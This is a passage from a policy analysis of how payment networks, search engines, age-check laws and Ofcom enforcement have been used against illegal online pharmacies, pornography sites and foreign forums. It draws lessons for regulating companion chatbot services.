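Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion spam links over three months. They traced those advertising drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software to 45 programmes, 30 of which sold pharmaceuticals. They then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card each time and avoiding prescription drugs for legal reasons. Seventy-six payments went through, and the card issuer's records identified the merchant's bank for each.

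Only 13 banks served these programmes, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind more than 95 per cent of the spam. This shows how few banks were willing to take these customers. The 95 per cent is a share of advertising rather than sales, and it includes spam for watches and software, so it doesn't measure the three banks' share of the online drug trade.

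Domain registration was concentrated too, with one Russian registrar, NauNet, supplying almost 40 per cent of the domains. But a seller could buy a new domain for under a dollar and choose from about 900 accredited registrars, some of which ignored complaints. Hosting started at about $30 a month. A new merchant account required days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no intermediary that would provide one in less than five days. When they continued ordering for another four months, they found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one of the banks had not appeared in the earlier orders.

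Closing an account also costs the seller money it has already earned. Banks commonly withheld 10 per cent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a merchant accused of a crime could lose all the withheld money. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) estimated that a large programme could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars this way, and in many cases more than a million.

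Registrars that cooperate are still worth approaching, because a VPN can't get round a suspended domain. Registries, which run a whole domain ending such as .com, have wider reach. In 2020 the American government ran a 120-day trial in which three registries acted on its reports of sites selling opioids. Nearly 30 sites went offline, which is very few compared with the tens of thousands of domains in *Click Trajectories*.

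### What the sellers' own accounts show

A feud between two Russian businesses led to leaks of both sides' databases, exposing the trade's finances. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) used the databases to study GlavMed and SpamIt, which had the same owners, and their rival RX-Promotion. The three programmes had combined sales of more than $185 million. The researchers checked the data against their own earlier purchases and found every order recorded correctly.

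Most of the customers were American. Repeat orders made up 27 per cent of GlavMed's revenue and 38 per cent of SpamIt's, which suggests that the pharmacies did not simply take people's money without sending the drugs. Low prices were part of the attraction. Ten tablets of generic Viagra cost about $43 at GlavMed before shipping, while the branded version cost $194 from a legitimate retailer.

The programmes made less profit than their prices suggest. Of every $100 that RX-Promotion took between March and September 2010, about $38 went to affiliates, $18 to drugs and shipping, and $13 to payment processing. Domains cost $1.50 and servers less than a dollar. After other expenses, the owners kept about $16. If a regulator had forced the programme to buy twice as many domains, that would barely have reduced its profit, but losing card payments could have eliminated it.

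In May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, an Icelandic bank closed the accounts that the RX-Promotion programme used for controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants. These products brought in nearly half the programme's revenue when customers could pay for them by card. It took 12 weeks to arrange new accounts, in Azerbaijan. Revenue dropped sharply in the meantime, and the programme made a loss in at least one month, partly because of fines. But in September it had its best month of the period, with a profit margin above 30 per cent.

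### Complaints to the card networks

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. It classed pharmacies as high-risk merchants, allowed only well-capitalised banks to sign up new ones online, and raised its fines. Around the same time, the card networks agreed with brand owners and the White House on a faster complaints process. A brand owner would make a test purchase and report it to the network, which identified the merchant's bank and told it to act or face fines. A bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to handle Visa payments.

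This gave an American complainant power over a bank in Baku through the bank's contract with Visa, without going to court in Azerbaijan. Levchenko and colleagues pointed out that the sales may not even have been illegal there.

*Priceless* tracked 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of counterfeit software. The researchers placed 429 successful orders over about two years and obtained details of roughly 170 complaints. In nearly every case, an account that received a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The figures below show what happened when the researchers next ordered from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

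| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, after complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through at another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove pharmacies away from their banks, but didn't make them any more likely to stop taking cards. Software sellers fared worse, though the table covers only 16 software accounts and 32 pharmacy accounts after a complaint. McCoy and colleagues credit the way one large software company ran its campaign, pursuing every programme at once and complaining about each new account as soon as it appeared. A bank that took on one of these sellers could therefore expect trouble within weeks. In late 2011 a participant on a Russian forum wrote that all such programmes had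 closed, which was nearly true. Two survived by removing the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for a complaint, and no other software company took over the campaign.

The complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies had more money to spend on evading them. Many disguised their payments with false category codes. In 2010 about 90 per cent of pharmacy transactions carried the correct code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70 per cent carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics. Some drug and software sellers ran payments through other companies' accounts, and one software seller used those of a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements were fragile because a bank that discovered one had its own reasons to close the account.

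Other pharmacies tried to keep out the test buyers by telephoning new customers or asking for identity documents. To avoid detection, one programme began asking for a scan of the prescription, which was roughly what the law required. Sales suffered. An affiliate of a programme that demanded photo identification complained that only about a tenth of orders were going through. Another wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm". The leaked accounts stop before this campaign, so the main evidence of its effect on revenue is complaints like these, which may be unreliable because the affiliates were angry.

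One programme, 4RX, stopped offering Visa to Americans after losing several accounts but still offered it to Europeans. This was a partial success for American regulators. Programmes that lost card payments altogether tried money transfers, electronic cheques and Bitcoin, with little success at the time because customers found cards easier.

### Google's $500 million

American prosecutors also targeted search advertising. In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for carrying adverts from Canadian pharmacies that were illegally shipping prescription drugs to Americans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, Google had known since 2003 that such shipments were generally illegal. Google blocked pharmacies in other countries from advertising to Americans but let the Canadian ones continue, and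 its staff helped some of them improve their adverts and websites.

The case began with a fugitive in Mexico who had been advertising illegal drugs through Google. After his arrest he cooperated with investigators, who set up undercover websites and advertised drugs on them. Google admitted that it had improperly helped the pharmacies, and said in a statement quoted in AFP's *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (2011) that it was "obvious with hindsight" that it should not have allowed the adverts.

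The forfeiture reflected both Google's revenue from the adverts and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. The government would have struggled to collect the pharmacies' revenue from them directly. An intermediary that must forfeit its customers' revenue as well as its own has a strong reason to turn those customers away.

Google had already changed its policy in 2009, after learning of the investigation. It began requiring certification from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which represents American pharmacy regulators and did not certify Canadian online pharmacies. Other large search engines followed within a year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Online sponsored ad ban has limited impact on consumer access*.

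The ban covered adverts but not ordinary search results, so Chesnes, Dai and Jin (2014), in *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search*, could test whether customers clicked on ordinary results instead. They used records of clicks following health-related searches and compared the banned pharmacies with a group weighted to resemble them. The version of the paper published in 2017 reports that pharmacies without the required certificate received fewer clicks. Those certified by another body recovered part of the loss through ordinary results, while those with no certificate recovered much less, perhaps because the ban had made customers more worried about quality.

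"Limited impact" fairly describes the ban's effect on the better-known foreign pharmacies, but the ban worked better against the sellers that worried regulators most. It seems to have had the least effect on customers who already knew which pharmacy they wanted.

### The trade since then

Unlicensed pharmacies are still easy to find. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy has for years estimated that about 95 per cent of websites selling prescription drugs operate illegally, and common estimates put the number of illegal sites at 35,000 or more. Neither figure is a good measure of sales. In 2010, Levchenko and colleagues traced more than 54,000 domains to 30 pharmacy programmes, so a large number of websites can belong to a few businesses.

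Interpol coordinates regular police raids under the name Operation Pangea. In the six-month round that ended in May 2025, police in 90 countries arrested 769 people, seized medicines worth about $65 million and shut down some 13,000 websites, social media pages, channels and bots. The seized medicines were worth roughly as much as one large operator, GlavMed and SpamIt, sold in 2009 (about $68 million).

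Illegal online pharmacies now also sell weight-loss injections. In a study published in 2024, researchers from Hungary and the United States tried to buy semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, from six of them. Three sent vials that were far less pure than their labels claimed and contained more of the drug than stated. The other three sent nothing and demanded payment of invented customs fees. By 2025, sellers were also offering retatrutide, an experimental drug that no regulator had yet approved. In October that year, British officials raided a workshop in Northampton and found more than 2,000 weight-loss pens ready to be shipped, some of them containing retatrutide. Cheaper legal drugs might draw some buyers back. Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, began selling a pill version in the United States in January 2026, with a starting dose at $149 a month, but it is hard to tell how much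 business illegal sellers have lost to it.

Some of today's products are much more dangerous than the generic Viagra of 2010. In 2024 American prosecutors charged 18 people over fake online pharmacies that had sold pills containing fentanyl, and linked the pills to at least nine deaths. Euronews' *Counterfeit medicine trade* (2026) reported in September that online pharmacies were selling deadly fake painkillers across Europe. High prices and the lack of a prescription would have sent many buyers online anyway, so these harms don't show that card rules drove people to such sites.

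Many sellers now find customers on Telegram, WhatsApp or social media and take cryptocurrency or direct bank transfers. A seller working through private messages may have no domain for a registrar to suspend and no merchant account for Visa to close. Bitcoin, which had not worked for the pharmacies in 2012, is now familiar to far more people. But buying coins and sending them to a stranger is still more trouble than typing in a card number, and the buyer can't ask a bank for a refund. These sellers' financial records haven't leaked, so there is no good measure of how many customers this puts off.

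### Applying this to companion chatbots

Payment pressure can work even when the seller ships nothing. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that charge a fee to flood a chosen website with traffic until it fails. Undermining their payment systems could limit their operations. A companion service that relies on subscriptions is similarly exposed, perhaps more so, because closing its merchant account can stop renewals as well as new sales. A regulator could identify the service's bank by buying a month's subscription.

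However, the regulator would need more than a test purchase to support a complaint. Visa requires a sale to be legal in both the customer's and the merchant's countries, and selling prescription drugs without a licence plainly breaks that rule. Selling a companion subscription to an adult is usually lawful. The violation would be the provider's failure to check ages or what its chatbot writes to a child, and a card network may not want to judge either. A formal finding by the regulator would make the network's decision easier. Brand owners also did much of the work against pharmacies and counterfeit software at their own expense, but few companies have a similar reason to pursue companion services.

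Search advertising is a closer parallel to companion services, since a new service also has to find users. But Google could rely on an existing body to certify pharmacies. Without an equivalent for companion services, a search engine would have to examine each one itself or work from a regulator's list of offenders. An advertising ban would also do little to stop teenagers who already know the name of a service or hear about it from friends.

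Online pharmacies have to send their pills through the post, where customs officers can seize them, and someone has to make and pack them in a building that police can raid. A chatbot's replies cross the border instantly, and the service can run inside the messaging apps that drug sellers use. It can also be free, and children often have no card of their own, so cutting off payments would mostly affect them indirectly, by removing the adult subscriptions that fund the free version. A commercial service with many users still has to cover its computing bills, but a hobbyist running a downloaded model for a few hundred people may be able to pay them out of pocket, leaving no customer payments for banks to block.

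## Pornography: age checks in Britain, France and the American states

Online pornography resembles companion chatbots more than betting or pills do. It is legal for adults, much of it is free, and it crosses borders entirely as data. Most of the companies are based outside the jurisdictions that regulate them. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, is headquartered in Canada, and the company that owns XVideos and XNXX is Czech. Britain, France and half of the American states have told such companies to keep children off their sites.

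### Who obeyed in Britain

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites with user-uploaded pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance. Sites that publish only their own material have had a similar duty since January 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, accepts methods such as matching a live face to a passport photo, estimating age from a selfie or checking a credit card, but not ticking a box that says "I am over 18".

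The ten most visited sites soon added checks. By the end of January 2026, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin* (2026), 77 of the top 100 pornography services had age checks and another 7 had blocked visitors from Britain. The other 16 had done neither. The count is a poor measure of where people go, and it can understate progress, because a site that ignores the law may enter the top 100 by picking up visitors from sites that obey it.

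AVS Group, a company with an address in Belize, ran 18 sites that Ofcom began investigating within days of the July deadline. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance* (2025) reports that some of the sites had no age check. Others asked for a photo but didn't test whether it showed a live person, so a child could upload a picture of an adult. In December, Ofcom fined AVS £1 million for the age-check failures and £50,000 for ignoring a formal request for information, and gave it 72 hours to comply before a further penalty of £1,000 a day began.

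AVS then put suitable checks on all 18 sites. It incurred only £8,000 in daily penalties for the missing checks, so it was about eight days late. But it still had not given Ofcom a full list of its sites when the penalties for that failure ended in February, and by 9 March 2026 it had paid none of the fines due.

A company with no obvious British assets thus changed its product while refusing to pay. AVS hasn't explained why, but it also risked losing its British audience. When Ofcom (2025) announced the fine, it said it could also ask a court for business disruption measures, including site blocking. Losing British users would cost AVS money every month, whereas a company in Belize loses very little by leaving a fine unpaid.

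Other providers responded in similar ways:

- Youngtek Solutions, which runs four sites, was about two months late in adding checks. Ofcom (2026) fined it £600,000 the following May.
- The provider of Fapello blocked British visitors. Ofcom (2026) fined it £630,000 in July.
- The provider of Xgroovy had added checks by the time Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000 in September.

These cases take a long time. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists a £285,000 fine on 27 November 2026 for the provider of Porntrex, just over a year after Ofcom opened its investigation. A provider that delays age checks during an investigation can attract visitors who don't want to prove their age.

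Pornhub introduced checks in July 2025, but early in 2026 its owner, Aylo, closed the site to British visitors who did not already have an account. In May, Figueiredo (2026), in *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks*, reported that Aylo would admit new visitors if Apple had verified their age on their device. On 23 September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo was meeting its duties. Ofcom suspects that Aylo did not test the new system properly before launching it, and says that the site remains responsible wherever the check takes place. California plans to have companion apps rely on a similar signal from the phone. If Ofcom rules against Aylo, companion apps might not be able to rely on that signal in Britain, even if California accepts it.

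### What Americans searched for instead

Louisiana's age-check law took effect in January 2023, and other states copied it. Most of these laws cover sites on which at least a third of the material is pornographic. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas version by six votes to three in June 2025. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counted 25 states with active laws in January 2026.

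Pornhub, one of the two biggest sites, checked ages in Louisiana, but as other states passed laws, it blocked everyone in nearly all of them, including adults. XVideos, the other, ignored the laws. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to compare demand for a site that complied with demand for one that did not.

They used Google Trends, which shows how often people in a state search for a term, on a scale where 100 is the busiest week. A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake a national trend for an effect of the law, so they used a method called synthetic control. For a single state, it starts with other states that have no such law. The researchers look for weights, *w*, that are never negative and add up to one, so that the weighted average of those states' scores follows the first state's score as closely as possible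 before its law begins. They keep calculating that average afterwards as an estimate of what would have happened without the law. The effect in week *t* is the gap between the two:

effect(*t*) = *Y*(*t*) − Σ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ(*t*),

where *Y* is the score in the state with the law and *Y*ⱼ is the score in comparison state *j*. Because the states acted at different times, the main results come from a more general version that estimates the trends the states share and how strongly each state follows them.

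The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering result later, though they revised the plan along the way. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 per cent lower than the method predicted, while searches for XVideos were 48.1 per cent higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6 per cent higher.

Searches for XVideos rose by almost the same percentage as searches for Pornhub fell, but people had searched for Pornhub about three times as often. If XVideos began with 100 searches and Pornhub with 300, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. The gain at XVideos therefore offset just under a third of the loss at Pornhub, and searches for the two sites together fell by about a quarter. The two sites make up only about 40 per cent of the market, so some of the missing searches may have gone to other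 sites.

The preprint of *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) also gives separate results for Louisiana, the only state studied where Pornhub stayed open and checked ages. The figures below are changes in points on the Google Trends scale.

| Search term | Louisiana (Pornhub checked ages) | All states studied (Pornhub mostly left) |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −36.5 | −33.8 |
| XVideos | +24.5 | +27.9 |
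| VPN | +3.3 (not statistically significant) | +13.3 |

Louisiana's check was unusually private, since it told the site only that the visitor was over 18. Searches for Pornhub still fell about as much as they did in places where the site had blocked access. Louisiana is only one state, and it was the first, but the result suggests that many adults respond to an age check much as they do to a blocked site. Adults in Louisiana had less reason to look for a VPN than those in the blocked places, because they could still get in by proving their age. New York's chatbot law lets adults who skip the check use a restricted version. Pornography sites offer no such version, so the American results may overstate how many adults would leave a companion service.

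Searches are an imperfect record of visits, because a regular visitor may type in the site's address or use a bookmark. Google also locates people by IP address, so a Texan who has turned on a VPN may appear to be searching from another state or country. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, repeated part of the analysis and found that the increase in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks. People may have lost interest, or those who wanted a VPN may already have had one.

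### Following the same people

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided some of these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 Americans who had let the research company Comscore track their devices. Comscore knows roughly where its panellists live, so using a VPN does not hide which state they live in. The economists compared time spent on pornography sites in states that Pornhub had just blocked and states where it was still available. They measured the longer-term effects from about one to two months after each block.

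For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 sites before the restrictions, they found that:

- about 50 hours had been on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there;
- about 30 hours continued on sites that had restricted access, mostly through VPNs;
- about 10 hours moved from those sites to ones that ignored the law;
- about 10 hours stopped.

The 30 hours attributed to VPNs are inferred from time people spent on sites that should have been closed to them. The records don't show whether they used a VPN. The figure also includes time spent by any adults who proved their age where a site allowed it, though Brown and colleagues think there were few of them.

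These results support the claim that users get round restrictions, but they give less support to the argument that restrictions backfire. About as many hours stopped as moved. Assuming every hour on the restricted sites did equal harm, total harm would rise only if an hour on the sites people moved to did more than twice as much. Almost all of the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX, large sites that work much like Pornhub, and the economists found no meaningful movement to obscure ones. It would be hard to argue that XVideos is twice as harmful as Pornhub, though nobody has measured this.

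Sites that ignored the law weakened it more than users' workarounds did. These sites already accounted for half of viewing time, and their owners faced little legal trouble during the study, which ended in 2024. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX. The American evidence therefore shows what happens when a law restrains the market leader but not its two main rivals, much as the British piracy block of 2012 covered only The Pirate Bay.

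Britain is a better test of broad enforcement, but its data on adults are cruder. TechRadar's *The age verification effect* reported Pornhub's claim that British visits had fallen by 77 per cent since July 2025. Pornhub had a reason to publicise a large fall because it was campaigning against checks by individual sites. It would also count a British visitor using a Dutch VPN server as Dutch. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported that Ofcom had also recorded a sharp and immediate fall in visits to popular pornography sites, and a surge in VPN use.

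Ofcom estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in mid-August. By November the number had fallen to about 900,000. Some of the new users may have wanted to avoid age checks on social media or forums rather than on pornography sites.

Some people clearly did move to sites without checks. Tech Policy Press noted that such sites had large increases in British visitors during the first month. Percentage increases can mislead here too, because a small site can double its traffic by gaining a tiny share of Pornhub's former audience. As more of the top 100 sites added checks that autumn and winter, people also had fewer familiar alternatives. Brown and colleagues divided people's time in the United States into hours that stopped, moved or continued through a VPN, but no British study has yet done the same.

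### Whether the children moved

None of this traffic data shows how minors responded to the laws, because Google Trends doesn't report ages and the Comscore panel included only adults. The laws could still have protected children well if most of the traffic that moved to XVideos came from adults annoyed by the checks, but they did little for children if much of it came from teenagers.

Brown and colleagues found two indirect clues about minors, and they conflict. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop watching than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers may do the same. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which could mean that children using the family computer had stopped watching. The economists called the evidence on minors inconclusive.

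Britain has some direct evidence on the effect of age checks. In data that Ofcom published in 2026, 8 per cent of children who go online tried to reach pornography. Half of those children reached only sites with age checks. Of all these children's visits to pornography sites, 87 per cent lasted under 30 seconds and 65 per cent under 10. Ofcom concluded that the checks were an effective deterrent.

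Short visits could mean that children met a check and left, but children may also have made many short visits before the law. Ofcom's *Children’s passive online measurement pornography services report* explains that researchers tracked the children's devices from October 2025 to March 2026, when the duties were already in force, so the study can't show whether visits became shorter. Only five children took part in both phases of the study and visited pornography sites in both. The other half of the children who tried to reach pornography got to at least one site without a check. That is a much larger share than the 16 unrestricted services in the top 100 would suggest, perhaps because children who meet a check go on to another site or use smaller sites outside the list.

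PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* describes a survey in which only 5 per cent of children said they had bypassed an age check, although 16 per cent thought they could. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months. Children may not admit to bypassing a check, and they also use VPNs for other reasons, such as reaching games blocked on a school network. Together, the bypass and VPN figures don't suggest that most British teenagers routinely bypass the checks, but they don't measure how much time those who do spend on unrestricted sites.

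Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*, which presents its results as early findings, lists more than 69 million completed checks on a sample of 32 services between July and December 2025. Those services included social media and dating apps, and one person may have completed several checks. Still, the total shows that a great many people will complete a check to keep using a service they want.

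### France and the company that walked out

Arcom, the French regulator of broadcasting and online platforms, has more direct powers than Ofcom. Under a law of May 2024, it can order internet providers to block a pornography site without first going to a judge. Its technical standard requires sites to offer an age check with "double anonymity", in which the site does not learn who the visitor is and the company checking their age does not learn which site they want to visit.

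European law made these powers harder to use. Pornhub's European operator is in Cyprus, and those of XVideos and XNXX are in the Czech Republic. Under the European Union's e-commerce rules, an online company answers mainly to the member state where it is established. Another state can act against a particular service to protect children, but must normally ask the home state to act first. In early 2025, French ministers issued an order naming 17 services established elsewhere in the EU and gave them three months to comply.

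Aylo closed Pornhub, YouPorn and RedTube to French visitors on 4 June 2025, days before the deadline. On 16 June a Paris court suspended the ministers' order while judges considered whether it complied with EU law, and Aylo reopened the sites. On 15 July the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reinstated the order, and Aylo closed them again. Proton, a Swiss VPN company, said that its French sign-ups rose by 1,000 per cent within half an hour of the first closure. The claim is good publicity for Proton, and without customer numbers it is a poor measure of how many people kept watching.

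The French government won its main court cases a year later. *Coup dur pour Pornhub* (Musset, 2026) reported on 8 June that the Paris administrative court had rejected Aylo's challenges to the age-check rules. On 16 June the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a challenge by two Czech providers. According to *Frankreich darf Pornoseiten zu Alterskontrollen zwingen* (Koever, 2026), it held that France may, in certain circumstances, require age checks from companies established in other EU countries. The ruling removed Aylo's best hope of defeating the law in principle.

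Arcom then went after smaller sites. In July 2026 it targeted 31 more, bringing the total to 66, according to *Sites pornographiques* (Boero, 2026). Aylo kept lobbying, and in August *Devant l'Arcom, PornHub dénonce le contrôle d'âge par les sites* (Rees, 2026) reported that Pornhub had written to Arcom to attack the whole system of checks by individual sites. Pornhub wants the makers of phones and computers, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to be responsible instead, according to *Vérification d'âge sur Internet* (Leduc, 2026).

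This proposal would move the cost of checking ages from Aylo to other companies, but it has some merit. A phone with its owner's age recorded as 14 can send that information to a site even when a VPN is running. As Brown and colleagues point out, this would not stop anyone from switching to a site that ignores the signal.

France did not have to block Pornhub, because Aylo chose to withdraw it in protest. This kept out children without a VPN at least as well as an age check would have, but it also shut out adults. Aylo could afford to leave because France was one of its many markets. A companion service that earns a large share of its revenue in one country would find it harder to leave. The European dispute would matter only to some companion services, because a provider in Cyprus could argue that it answers to Cypriot regulators, but one in Hong Kong or California could not.

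### What the card networks made Pornhub do

Pornhub removed most of its library in December 2020, within ten days of a newspaper article and without any new law. On 4 December the *New York Times* published an article by its columnist Nicholas Kristof about videos of child abuse and rape on the site. Visa and Mastercard said they would review their links with its owner, then called MindGeek. On 8 December, Pornhub banned uploads from unverified users and removed most download buttons. Two days later both card networks stopped processing payments on the site. On 14 December Pornhub took down every video from an unverified uploader, millions in all.

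The newspaper article, the threat of lawsuits and anger among politicians also put pressure on Pornhub, so the card networks weren't solely responsible for its changes. But Pornhub had faced bad publicity for years, and it took its most drastic step right after it lost card payments. In 2021 Mastercard went further, telling banks that serve adult sites to make sure those sites verified the age and identity of everyone who uploaded or appeared in a video, and reviewed material before publishing it. The rule reached sites around the world through their banks, including many in countries with no such law.

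Pornhub survived losing card payments because it makes much of its money from advertising. The loss hurt its paid subscriptions, but free viewers could carry on as before. Brown and colleagues cite research by Madio and others, based on website traffic data, which found that the purge sent some visitors to competing sites. A free companion service would have higher running costs to cover, because it must generate new replies for each user, while Pornhub can show the same stored video millions of times.

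In 2025, pressure on payment companies affected lawful products. That July, an Australian campaign group called Collective Shout published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving the game shops Steam and Itch.io because they sold games about rape and incest. Steam introduced a rule against content that might break the standards of card networks and banks, and removed some sexual games. Itch.io hid all of its thousands of adult games from search while it worked out which ones its payment companies would accept. Many of the developers had broken no law and had nothing to do with the games in the letter. Itch.io began restoring free adult games about a week later.

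It was hard to tell who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Each company in the chain had a reason to be stricter than the one above it, since losing card payments would cost a shop far more than losing a few games. No regulator had made a decision that developers could appeal.

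Companion services face the same problem, because a cautious bank may find it easier to drop every romantic chatbot than to work out which ones let children in. A formal finding against a named company would limit this, provided the regulator also told the card network when the company had complied.

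## Britain against 4chan and a suicide forum: fines, foreign courts and blocking orders

Most of the pornography companies in Ofcom's early cases wanted to keep their British visitors, so even AVS Group, which did not pay its fines, added age checks. Two American discussion forums have been harder to deal with. 4chan, an anonymous message board with very little moderation, has refused to pay Ofcom or cooperate with it. On the other, which Ofcom does not name, users encourage and assist suicide. The forum shut out most British users while Ofcom was preparing to go to court, which left Ofcom with no legal grounds to continue.

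### From an information notice to a court order

A foreign service falls under the Online Safety Act if it has "links with the United Kingdom". A service with a large number of British users has such links. So does one that people in Britain can use and that poses a material risk of significant harm to them, which is how the suicide forum qualified. Enforcement usually goes through five stages:

1. Ofcom sends the provider an information notice. It often asks for the written assessment of illegal content that the provider has to keep. Ignoring the notice is a criminal offence.
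2. If Ofcom suspects a breach, it opens an investigation, and the provider must cooperate.
3. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that the provider broke the rules, it issues a provisional notice of contravention. The provider can then respond. The suicide forum had ten working days.
4. Ofcom issues its final ruling, called a confirmation decision. It can order specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Daily penalties can follow. The provider has at least 28 days to pay.
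5. If the breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures.

The milder of these measures is a service restriction order, set out in *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 144* (2023). It requires other businesses, in Britain or abroad, to stop supporting or promoting the service. These can include payment companies, search engines, social media sites and advertising networks.

Before making the order, a court must find that the provider has broken a requirement and is still breaking it. It must also find that one of four conditions holds: the provider has ignored changes that Ofcom ordered; it has failed to pay a fine under a decision that ordered no changes; it would probably ignore an order from Ofcom to make changes; or the circumstances or risks justify going to court without waiting. Finally, the court must decide that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to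 people in Britain and proportionate to the risk, taking into account the rights of the provider, the other businesses and the service's British users.

Section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* provides for access restriction orders, which cover internet providers and app stores. To make one, the court must also find that a service restriction order has failed to prevent "significant harm", or would be unlikely to prevent it. Parliament thus treated both blocking and app store removal as last resorts. Ofcom would have to explain why payment and search measures are not enough before a court could make Apple or Google remove a companion app.

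Neither kind of order can be used against some companion services, because the Act does not yet regulate them. The law firm Linklaters (2026) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to close this gap by regulation, and Linklaters expected them to do so by the end of the year.

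### 4chan's refusal and its American lawsuit

Ofcom decided that the Act covered 4chan because the site claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7 per cent of them British, and used those figures to sell advertising. It sent 4chan an information notice on 14 April 2025, according to extracts from the later court opinion published by the American magazine Reason. 4chan did not supply its risk assessment. It answered Ofcom's provisional notice that August by invoking the US First Amendment's protection of free speech and objecting to how Ofcom had served the papers.

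Ofcom's fines against 4chan have reached £546,000, which 4chan refuses to pay. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight* (Curcio, 2026) lists a £20,000 fine in October 2025 for withholding information, followed by £6,000 in daily penalties. In March 2026 Ofcom added £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the site's terms of service.

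In August 2025, 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Both said they had no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States, and asked the court to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026.

The decision rested on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which generally bars lawsuits against foreign governments and their agencies in American courts. The forums argued that the law's exception for commercial activity applied. Contreras disagreed because Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses do not do. He wrote that the forums had failed because they were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

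Contreras also described how the shield might work. These remarks were not necessary to his decision, so they don't bind other judges, but they are the best available guide to what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), by 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne, quotes them at length.

Contreras reasoned that Ofcom would probably have to enforce a judgment in the United States, because 4chan says it has nothing abroad, and that 4chan could defend itself there. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He cited *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff*, a 1995 case in which the same Washington court declined to enforce a British libel award.

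His other point, which doesn't depend on free speech, is that American courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments. These punish an offence against a state rather than compensate a person for a loss. An Ofcom fine compensates nobody, so a judge could well consider it penal.

This could matter for the largest fine. Since the Supreme Court has upheld Texas's age-check law, an American judge might find it constitutional to penalise 4chan for having no age checks, although 4chan may not carry enough pornography for the Texas law to apply. The rule on penal judgments could still protect 4chan, because it applies whatever the fine was for. The same rule would hinder any foreign regulator trying to collect a fine from an American companion chatbot company with no assets abroad.

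### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

Two bills in Congress would write much of this protection into law and give American companies the right to sue that Contreras denied them. *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) describes the first, which Representative Michael Rulli introduced on 27 August 2026. Representative Warren Davidson introduced the second, the HOMEFRONT Act, on 8 September. Byrne supports both bills and helped write the Wyoming bill on which they are modelled.

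Both bills would forbid American courts to enforce foreign penalties for speech that the First Amendment protects. R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* presents this as an extension of the SPEECH Act of 2010, which did the same for foreign libel judgments. Byrne accepts that judges already take this position, so the main change would be to let Americans sue a foreign regulator and to remove the immunity that defeated 4chan.

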